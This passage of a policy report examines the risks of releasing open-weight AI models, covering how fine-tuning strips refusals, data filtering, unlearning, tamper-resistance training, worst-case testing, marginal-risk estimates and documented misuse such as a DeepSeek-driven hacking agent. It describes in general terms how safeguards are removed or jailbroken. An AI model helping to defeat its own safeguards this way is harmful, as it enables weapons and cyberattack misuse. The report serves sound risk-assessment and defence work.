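Trials with people come closer to measuring whether a model helps someone do something they could not do otherwise. Researchers typically divide novices at random into two groups, one with a model and the internet and the other with only the internet, and give both the same laboratory task with harmless materials. The difference in success rates directly measures how much the model helped. However, the volunteers may be less determined than a terrorist group, and trials take long enough that newer models are usually available by the time the results come out. GLM-5.2's test scores are a reason for concern because they show that the model can answer many questions correctly and rarely refuses, but they don't measure how many more people could make a weapon with it, so they cannot replace such a trial.

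### Real attackers and real targets

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. Nobody is watching it, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers built in a way through. A bank's security team might block an attacker after the first clumsy attempt, so the cheap repeated attempts that make K3 worrying would help much less there. A small clinic without any security staff is closer to the simulation.

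In other ways, the range understates the danger. The model works alone there, but a competent hacker could get GLM-5.2 past the point where it stalled and then let it continue. Tests of a model on its own therefore show more about the risk from people with few skills than from experienced criminals, who may get a lot of use out of a model that cannot finish an attack by itself.

The most realistic recent test used software that people run, the Firefox browser. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. The published fixes gave the model a head start, as ExploitBench does, but real attackers can read them too. Mozilla can reduce this risk by delivering fixes sooner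 after publishing them.

None of the government tests covers a copy altered to make it more dangerous. CAISI used only prompts, so it calls its results on refusals a lower bound. A well-funded group could also train the model further on hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The government institutes' scores for a new frontier release are therefore best read as a minimum for what a skilled group could get out of the weights in a similar test.

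## Checking whether safeguards survive release

A developer can show before release that its model refuses dangerous requests, but anyone can alter the weights of an open-weight model once it is released. A government judging such a model therefore also needs to know what it can do without its safeguards. Researchers have found ways to make safeguards harder to remove, but these methods have been tested mostly on small models, and none has withstood every attack.

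### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. The developer then uses a much smaller amount of training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. This safety training changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights, and more fine-tuning can undo it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

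In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI reports that it used a little extra training to cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, while the model kept its scores on ordinary tests. Other methods of removing safeguards need no training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) mentions thousands of text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. Filters that a developer supplies alongside the weights are even weaker, because users can leave them out.

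The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models. It also describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of AI responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity with the guardrails still in place. Some attackers may therefore not need to modify a model to get such help.

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, because examples of good customer service or hospital notes don't train the model to refuse. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that a well-meaning company may then publish its adapted model or sell access to it, making the weakened model available to people who want to misuse it.

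### How much the refusals hide

Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them the "safety gap". They estimate it by calculating the following score before and after removing the safeguards:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a multiple-choice test about subjects related to weapons and hacking. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer.

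Suppose a small model is 30% accurate and a large one is 70% accurate, and both comply with 10% of dangerous requests. Their scores are 3% and 7%, so both look fairly safe. If someone removes the refusals completely, the scores rise to 30% and 70%, an increase of 27 percentage points for the small model and 63 for the large one.

These numbers are invented, but Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap widened as the models grew. Refusal tests therefore become a worse guide to an open-weight model's danger as the model gets more capable.

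The measure is rough because nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. The calculation assumes that a model that scores well on harmless questions would also give good answers to harmful ones. Still, the formula shows why refusals are a poor defence for open weights. Refusals lower only the compliance rate, which an attacker can raise again, so a more durable defence would have to lower the accuracy.

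### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material from the data before training begins is the most direct way to keep a model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and others without it.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents pass. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then checks the flagged documents and discards those it labels as risky. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the language model. A stricter version of the filter discarded everything the word list caught, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

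Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model has learned. On the standard test of this kind of biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, and they had no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

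The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for at least 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't affect the filtered models' scores, but it quickly disabled one of those added safeguards.

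This is the best published result for any defence, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars. Such an attacker would also need enough suitable text, and Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much that would hinder them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless article may contain one risky passage. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest token-filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less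 effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered models were also easier to teach to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model has to learn about a danger before it can recognise it.

Filtering worked less well in a real product, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but developers rarely publish them. The researchers also find that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for habits such as toxic language. Hacking knowledge may be especially hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much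 of the same information.

The known weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. A user could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search engine could find the information without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding and combining hundreds of papers, where a capable model would save the most work. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and a filtered model may be at the same disadvantage as an outsider. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

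### Unlearning what a model has learned

Unlearning is meant to suppress a model's knowledge of a subject after pretraining, so unlike filtering, it can be used on a model that already exists. A common method, RMU, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before.

Unlearning does very well in tests of the unaltered model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a model whose training data they had already filtered to remove medical content. This raised the model's error on medical questions more than three times as much as filtering alone. But fine-tuning removed almost all of the extra protection. Undoing filtering and RMU together took 150,000 tokens of medical papers, compared with 100,000 for filtering alone.

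Rathi and Radford saw the same rapid recovery. In their largest models, reversing token filtering took 13 times as much text as reversing RMU, and the gap grew with model size. The knowledge probably returns quickly because unlearning blocks access to it but leaves most of it in the weights. A developer that reports a low score after unlearning should therefore also report how long the score stays low under fine-tuning.

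### Training a model to resist tampering

Some methods prepare the model for an attack. One approach simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make less progress. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text disabled this safeguard.

The inventors of such methods often report that they withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested these methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Inventors usually test a method against the attacks it was designed for, but a real attacker can keep trying others.

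Circuit breaking helps with the main weakness of filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues combined the two, the model failed to answer dangerous biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt defeated every defence they tested.

Glarou and Jaggi tried suppressing the unwanted subject throughout pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text, using documents that the filter had removed. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

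| Defence | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. It reduced general ability only slightly. However, retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 0.01% of the text used to train that model, or perhaps 15 to 20 books. If the subject were medicine, an attacker could collect that much text in an afternoon.

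These figures look far worse for filtering than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers well, which it may do partly by picking up their style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. Both studies also used models that are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 2,700 times as many weights as the largest model in the table, so the trend may not continue that far.

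### Testing the worst case before release

No safeguard is certain to last, so a developer can assume that its safeguards will fail and measure how much harm the model could then do. In this worst-case testing, the developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as a capable criminal could, then decides whether to publish the original.

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss was the first large test of whether safeguards survive release. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. After removing the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

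The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it learned to use the browser better. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. It wasted time and gave up on promising approaches, and more hacking practice did not fix these general weaknesses. Without hints, it completed none of OpenAI's simulated network attacks.

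OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether the altered model reached the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not, which contributed to the decision to publish.

A test like this can still miss the worst case. OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were small and its software tools fairly simple. It also did not further pretrain the model on the biology documents that had been filtered out, which a determined attacker might try. The result applies only to methods available in August 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

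Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most-downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned removing unsafe training data, none mentioned training against tampering, and only gpt-oss came with tests of an altered model. Some companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

Thinking Machines has since tested its Inkling and Inkling-Small models in this way. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that developers cannot treat refusals as a lasting safeguard for open weights. The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and found these versions no more useful for weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. As described, the retraining was less demanding than OpenAI's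 because it aimed at compliance, not greater skill in biology or hacking. The Swiss team's tests of Apertus 1.5 were also of this simpler kind.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends worst-case testing for open-weight models, along with audits in which outsiders get full access to the model. An approving authority could reasonably ask for the model's score on the dangerous task with safeguards in place, after someone removes its refusals, and after further training on that task. It should also ask how much the developer spent on the attack, because a failed attack on a small budget is weak evidence that the safeguards hold.

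### What researchers still cannot do

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Several concern the defences above: which dangers filtering can prevent, whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text, and how to stop an altered model from using information it finds online. Researchers also have no standard set of attacks for testing safeguards, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another with slightly different settings.

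They also doubt whether tamper resistance can ever be a serious barrier, since even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. With enough data and training, someone can undo the safeguards on any model, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive enough to deter most people.

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting that produced a consensus on research priorities. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The group considers careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but thinks no one yet knows which abilities it works for. It also wants unlearning that survives fine-tuning, and better methods for worst-case tests. Because prevention may fail, it gives equal weight to research on helping society withstand misuse, for example by patching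 software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The group proposes that developers share the filters that remove weapons instructions and child abuse material from training data. This would suit the international bodies that want to promote open models. No company gains an advantage from keeping that material in, and a shared filter would help small national projects that cannot afford to build their own. The filters would need to work in many languages, which Casper and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

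The safeguards on closed models fail too, as supporters of open weights often point out. In a public competition in 2025, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI models in commercial use. OpenAI took such failures into account in its gpt-oss study. For biology, it compared the altered model with a version of o3 that had no refusals, because it assumed that a skilled attacker could get similar help from the public version through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

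But the developer of a closed model can still respond to a jailbreak after release, and the Singapore consensus notes that closed models' safeguards now take much more work to get around. An unskilled person may give up on a closed model but can download an open one that someone else has already altered. OpenAI's comparison is therefore fair for skilled attackers, but it probably understates how much an open-weight release helps unskilled ones.

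## Estimating how much risk a release adds

Tests of an altered model show what a criminal could do with it, but not how much harm its release would cause, because criminals already have other models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. A release's added risk, which much of the literature calls marginal risk, is the harm it makes possible beyond what these already allow. Estimating it means comparing the world with the release to the world without it. People who disagree about open weights often make different assumptions about the world without the release.

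### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, introduced the method for open models. They adapted it from the way computer security experts analyse threats. An assessor should:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, with what resources, and how. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because finding software flaws and writing malicious software need separate analyses.
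2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Measure the difference the model makes, compared with existing tools or with a more restricted release.
5. Subtract what new defences could prevent, including defences that use the model itself.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much risk open models add in two cases. They judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the added risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Once someone has fine-tuned an image model on a particular victim, people with no expertise can produce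 pictures far more easily than with Photoshop. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to stop them spreading, but websites could still remove the fine-tuned versions and the images.

They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The six could still be right, but none showed on its own that open models had increased the risk.

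The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date because open-weight models have begun to build working exploits. Released weights stay available indefinitely, but a risk assessment is only valid for the tools and defences that existed when it was made. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

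### A worked estimate

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small clinics. With existing tools, 2% succeed, which is 20 break-ins. With a new open-weight model, 3% would succeed, which is 30. The model would therefore add 10 break-ins a year.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase like this in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The 10 extra break-ins here sound alarming when described as "50% more break-ins" and trivial when described as "one percentage point."

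Now suppose another developer would publish an equally capable open model five months later anyway. From then on, criminals would have the ability with or without this release, so it accounts for only five months of extra break-ins, or about 4 in total.

Finally, suppose clinics and their software suppliers use the model to find and fix flaws, and this cuts successful attacks by a third. Break-ins would then fall from 30 to 20, the same number as before the release.

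As a formula:

added break-ins = T × [A₁ × s₁ × (1 − d) − A₀ × s₀]

T is the number of years until an equal open model would appear. A₀ and A₁ are the yearly attempts without and with the release, s₀ and s₁ are the corresponding success rates, and d is the share of attacks that would otherwise succeed but that defenders prevent by using the model. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

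| Assumption | Extra break-ins per year | Extra break-ins before an equal model appears |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, no defensive gain | 10 | 4.2 |
| Equal model after 3 months, not 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Equal model after 10 months | 10 | 8.3 |
| Success rate with the model 4%, not 3% | 20 | 8.3 |
| Defenders prevent a sixth of successes | 5 | 2.1 |
| Defenders prevent a third | 0 | 0 |
| Attackers also double their attempts | 40 | 16.7 |
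| Doubled attempts, and defenders prevent a third | 20 | 8.3 |

The number of attempts affects the result most in this table because the result is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the assessor underestimates either the attempts or the success rate with the model by 10%, the true number of added break-ins is 30% higher than the estimate. The same error in the lag changes the result by only about 10%.

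Evaluators can approximate success rates on simulated networks, but hardly anyone measures how many more attacks criminals would launch if each one became cheaper. An assessor who assumes that the number of attacks stays at 1,000 may therefore be leaving out most of the effect. Reporting "between 0 and 17, depending mainly on attempts and defences" would be more honest than reporting 4.

### What documented misuse can prove

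Real cases could supply better numbers, but few do. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence in 2025 of AI being used in real cyberattacks, and refer to security analyses by AI companies. These analyses cover use of a company's own service but not of downloaded weights, so published cases probably underrepresent open-weight models.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the most detailed case in July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent looked for targets, collected published attack code and started attacks without further help.

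*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent tried to exploit three vulnerabilities and failed because the targets required a login or had switched off automatic login. The hacker then attacked other software by hand and stole data through one flaw, but the campaign did not fully compromise any intended target. This is evidence that the model raised the number of attempts in the formula, but not that it raised the success rate.

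Unit 42 learned all this by luck. IT Brew reports that the agent accidentally started a file server that exposed the hacker's settings and chat logs. A more careful hacker might have left no sign of which model was involved.

The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began to hand routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

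The doubling suggests that the last two rows of the table are realistic. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the groups may have grown or received new orders at the same time. TeamT5 also couldn't always identify the model. DeepSeek runs an online service as well as publishing its weights, and the published weights made no difference if a hacker used that service.

Some of the same hackers also use closed models. TeamT5 found that one group had used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems, and the hacker in the Unit 42 case had tested American tools too. Without DeepSeek, these people might have put more effort into getting around a closed model's safeguards. TeamT5's chief analyst says getting around them takes much more work, which is a reason to think models with weak safeguards do add some risk.

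The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how easily people could blame the wrong kind of model. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know whether the attacker had used a closed model or an open-weight one. The following week, OpenAI publicly identified two of its own closed models as the ones used, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

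Documented cases can prove that criminals use open-weight models and for which tasks, but not how common this is or how many of the attacks would have happened anyway. We can conclude even less from a lack of documented cases.

### Comparing a release with models that already exist

Developers often defend a release by saying that models with similar abilities are already available. This argument is sound in principle, because if a criminal can already download an equally good model, a second one adds little risk.

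The estimated risk of a release depends on what the model is compared with, as OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 scored about the same. Compared with those two, gpt-oss seems to add almost no risk. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a comparison with a novice who has only a search engine might have shown a large difference.

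Closed developers reason similarly about their safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) read the 13 safety frameworks that AI organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, among them those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, included risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

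Williams and colleagues think companies will often get this comparison wrong. A company has trouble measuring even its own model's abilities, and it may not know about all of a rival's safeguards. Two models with different strengths may also do more harm together than either could alone. They add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

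An open release can therefore add risk indirectly, by giving closed developers a reason to loosen the limits on their own models. After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said he saw no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An estimate that covers only direct use of the new weights would miss this effect.

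Supporters of open weights are right that people can still get past a closed model's safeguards and use the abilities they restrict. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. Kapoor and colleagues advise assessors to check how well a closed model's safeguards work before treating it as the safe alternative. A fair comparison would estimate how many would-be attackers can get past those safeguards and how much it would cost them.

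### Small steps that add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. In the invented clinic example, this could happen if a different developer published a better open model every five months, and each model raised the success rate by another percentage point. Each developer would correctly calculate that its own release adds about 4 break-ins before the next model would have appeared.

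After five releases, the success rate is 7%, and clinics suffer 70 break-ins a year, up from 20. The developers' five estimates add up to about 21 extra break-ins. The actual number of extra break-ins over those 25 months is about 62, three times as many, because each developer treats the previous releases as part of the background.

The calculation also assumes that the next model will come regardless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies all account for the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* goes further and objects to the whole concept because it "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". This objection has some merit. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster, the total chance is 87.5%, and it falls only to 75% if one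 of them stops. That developer could truthfully report an added risk of 12.5 percentage points for a model that has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

One remedy is to keep the starting point constant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that companies or regulators first need a stable limit on tolerable risk. If the limit in the clinic example were 40 break-ins a year, the first two releases would pass and the third would fail, although each adds 10 break-ins.

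The third developer could fairly object that blocking its release would achieve little if a rival in another country published an equal model five months later. A limit on total risk only works if it applies to everyone who could exceed it, whereas a single developer can use the added-risk method. An approving authority should probably ask for one estimate of the harm compared with today's models and another compared with a fixed year. If the first is small and the second is large, blocking this one release won't help much, and the authority needs better defences or an agreement with other countries.

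### Whether the lag gives defenders time

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the lag in hacking ability is about four months on the cautious estimate. If closed developers give defenders early access to a new ability, defenders can fix flaws before everyone can download a model that has it. This is a good argument for early access, but it supports an open release only if defenders finish in time. A browser maker can send out a fix within days, but a clinic that takes six months to update its equipment would be exposed for two months if the lag were four.

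The lag helps even less against biological threats. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei expects a defence to take years even if the work goes as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

This argument also conflicts with the previous one, so a developer can't claim the full benefit of both for the same threat. If attackers can already get equivalent help from closed models, defenders have no head start. But if safeguards on closed models do hold attackers back, an equally capable open model adds more risk than its test scores suggest.

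A better test, proposed by Tse and colleagues, is whether defences improve and spread faster than open-weight models improve and attackers gain access to them. The answer can differ by country, so the same release may be tolerable for a country with a well-staffed national cyber agency but dangerous for a neighbour without one. After the attack, Hugging Face advised others to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a model they can run on their own machines. It had done the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, but most clinics have nobody to run such a model.

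### Whether restriction pushes users out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. If governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to shift to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of how people use AI.

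He supports this mainly with evidence from related cases:

- American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
- In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

Both show that people evade restrictions, and weights are much easier to smuggle than chips. But neither shows how many people would evade a restriction on open weights, or whether those people would be dangerous, since people may evade a ban for ordinary reasons, such as using a banned chatbot to write work emails.

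The argument also assumes that authorities can now see how people use open-weight models. They sometimes can when the model runs on a cloud service, and restrictions might well push those users towards private copies. But authorities can't see what someone already running DeepSeek at home does with it, whether or not they restrict the model. The risk of pushing users towards private copies is therefore a good argument against banning businesses from using models that are already public, but a weaker one against delaying a new model that nobody has downloaded yet. Gomes doesn't favour unrestricted openness either, and proposes controls built into the chips.

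### A small chance of catastrophe

The break-in example involves many small harms, so an average describes it fairly well. An average can mislead when the harm is a rare catastrophe such as a pandemic. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 100,000, and that such a pandemic would kill 10 million people. The release would then add an expected 100 deaths a year, although by far the most likely number in any year is zero. Opponents of release add that a developer can't undo the publication of a dangerous model, whereas waiting unnecessarily loses only some months of benefit.

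Critics can reply that no existing test can show whether the increase is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, so the expected toll could be 100 deaths or 1. Estimating expected deaths this way could also justify withholding biology textbooks. If an equally capable model would appear in five months anyway, delaying the release only postpones most of the risk, unless someone uses the time to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

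*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with such high stakes and so much uncertainty. It presents an alternative from climate and disaster planning, which tests each option against many possible futures and looks for one that does acceptably in most of them. For a model that scores highly on biology tests, this approach favours delaying the release of its weights until trials with people have measured how much it helps them. It gives no reason to delay a small translation model, which would not cause a pandemic in any plausible future. The risk of catastrophe therefore justifies caution mainly about a few very capable models.

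### Amodei and Hedlin on what to do

In his July statement, Amodei's greater concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little bearing on this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. His second concern is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, along with models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

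He would therefore use compulsory tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous. He says the tests would have to be global and include China to work. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them. He also mentions early research on training methods that could make open-weight models safer.

Hedlin is also concerned about misuse but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about what governments should promote. He argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, for three reasons. First, people will use open-weight models whatever the United States does, because of their price and flexibility. Second, if Americans stop releasing them, the world will use Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Third, a government whose own companies publish frontier weights can negotiate safety rules with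 China as an equal. Without such models, its proposals would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars in advance to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government should also favour such models when agencies need to customise AI or run it themselves. Closed developers could sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. He compares sharing safety methods with China to America's sharing of nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

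His plan depends on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which researchers do not yet have. Existing Chinese models would also remain available, and a criminal can choose the most permissive one. A safer American model would lower the risk mainly if Chinese developers adopted the same methods for later releases.

Amodei's plan has a different gap. Tests before release can estimate how often attacks using the model succeed, but they provide little evidence about how many people will attack or how quickly hospitals will repair their systems. In the clinic example, changing only those two assumptions moved the estimate from 0 to 40 extra break-ins a year. A testing authority would therefore need evidence about attackers and defenders as well as the model.

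## Choosing how to release, and what can be done afterwards

A developer that cannot tell how much risk a release would add has options between publishing the weights and keeping the model secret. It can give people limited access first, or publish a weaker version. These steps need to come before full publication, which cannot be undone.

### From hosted access to full release

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
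|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Retraining without the developer's knowledge; use on private machines | Users cannot work offline or keep a version for good | Users get around the safeguards, or thieves steal the weights |
| Vetted testers only | Use by anyone the developer has not approved | Most researchers and defenders have to wait | The developer approves the wrong people or overlooks the right ones |
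| Controlled download | Casual access to the weights | The developer has to check applicants and enforce security rules | One recipient leaks a copy |
| Delayed release | Misuse of private copies during the delay | Some weeks or months of benefit | Defenders do nothing with the time |
| Smaller or restricted version | Public access to the strongest abilities | Honest users get a weaker model too | The version is still dangerous, or users restore what is missing |
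| Full release | Dependence on the developer | All later control | People remove the safeguards |

Thinking Machines recommends releasing models as openly as the evidence supports, while helping defenders prepare for greater openness. For most models, that means full release straight away.

Researchers lose the most under hosted access. For them, Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, controlled environments where people can experiment with a model without downloading its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access further for the models best at hacking, and require organisations to register before using them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration can keep anonymous users away for as long as the developer likes, but somebody has to decide whom to trust. An American company can check a large American bank fairly easily, while a water utility in Laos might struggle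 to get onto the list.

Controlled download gives approved people the weights themselves. Özcan and colleagues compare it to dbGaP and UK Biobank, two collections of genetic and health data that only approved researchers can use, under security rules. But a single leak turns a controlled download into a full release. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Controlled download therefore suits a short list of laboratories much better than "all credentialed researchers".

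Engineers have looked for ways to hand over a model without handing over a usable copy. Casper and colleagues describe three:

- Split deployment puts some of the model's layers on the user's machine and keeps the rest on the developer's server. The two machines have to exchange data for every fragment of text, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden layers if they are only a small part of the model.
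- Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which many users don't have.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data that stays encrypted. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

None of these is ready for a frontier model, so in practice a developer has to choose from the table.

### The Concordia AI–Z.ai framework

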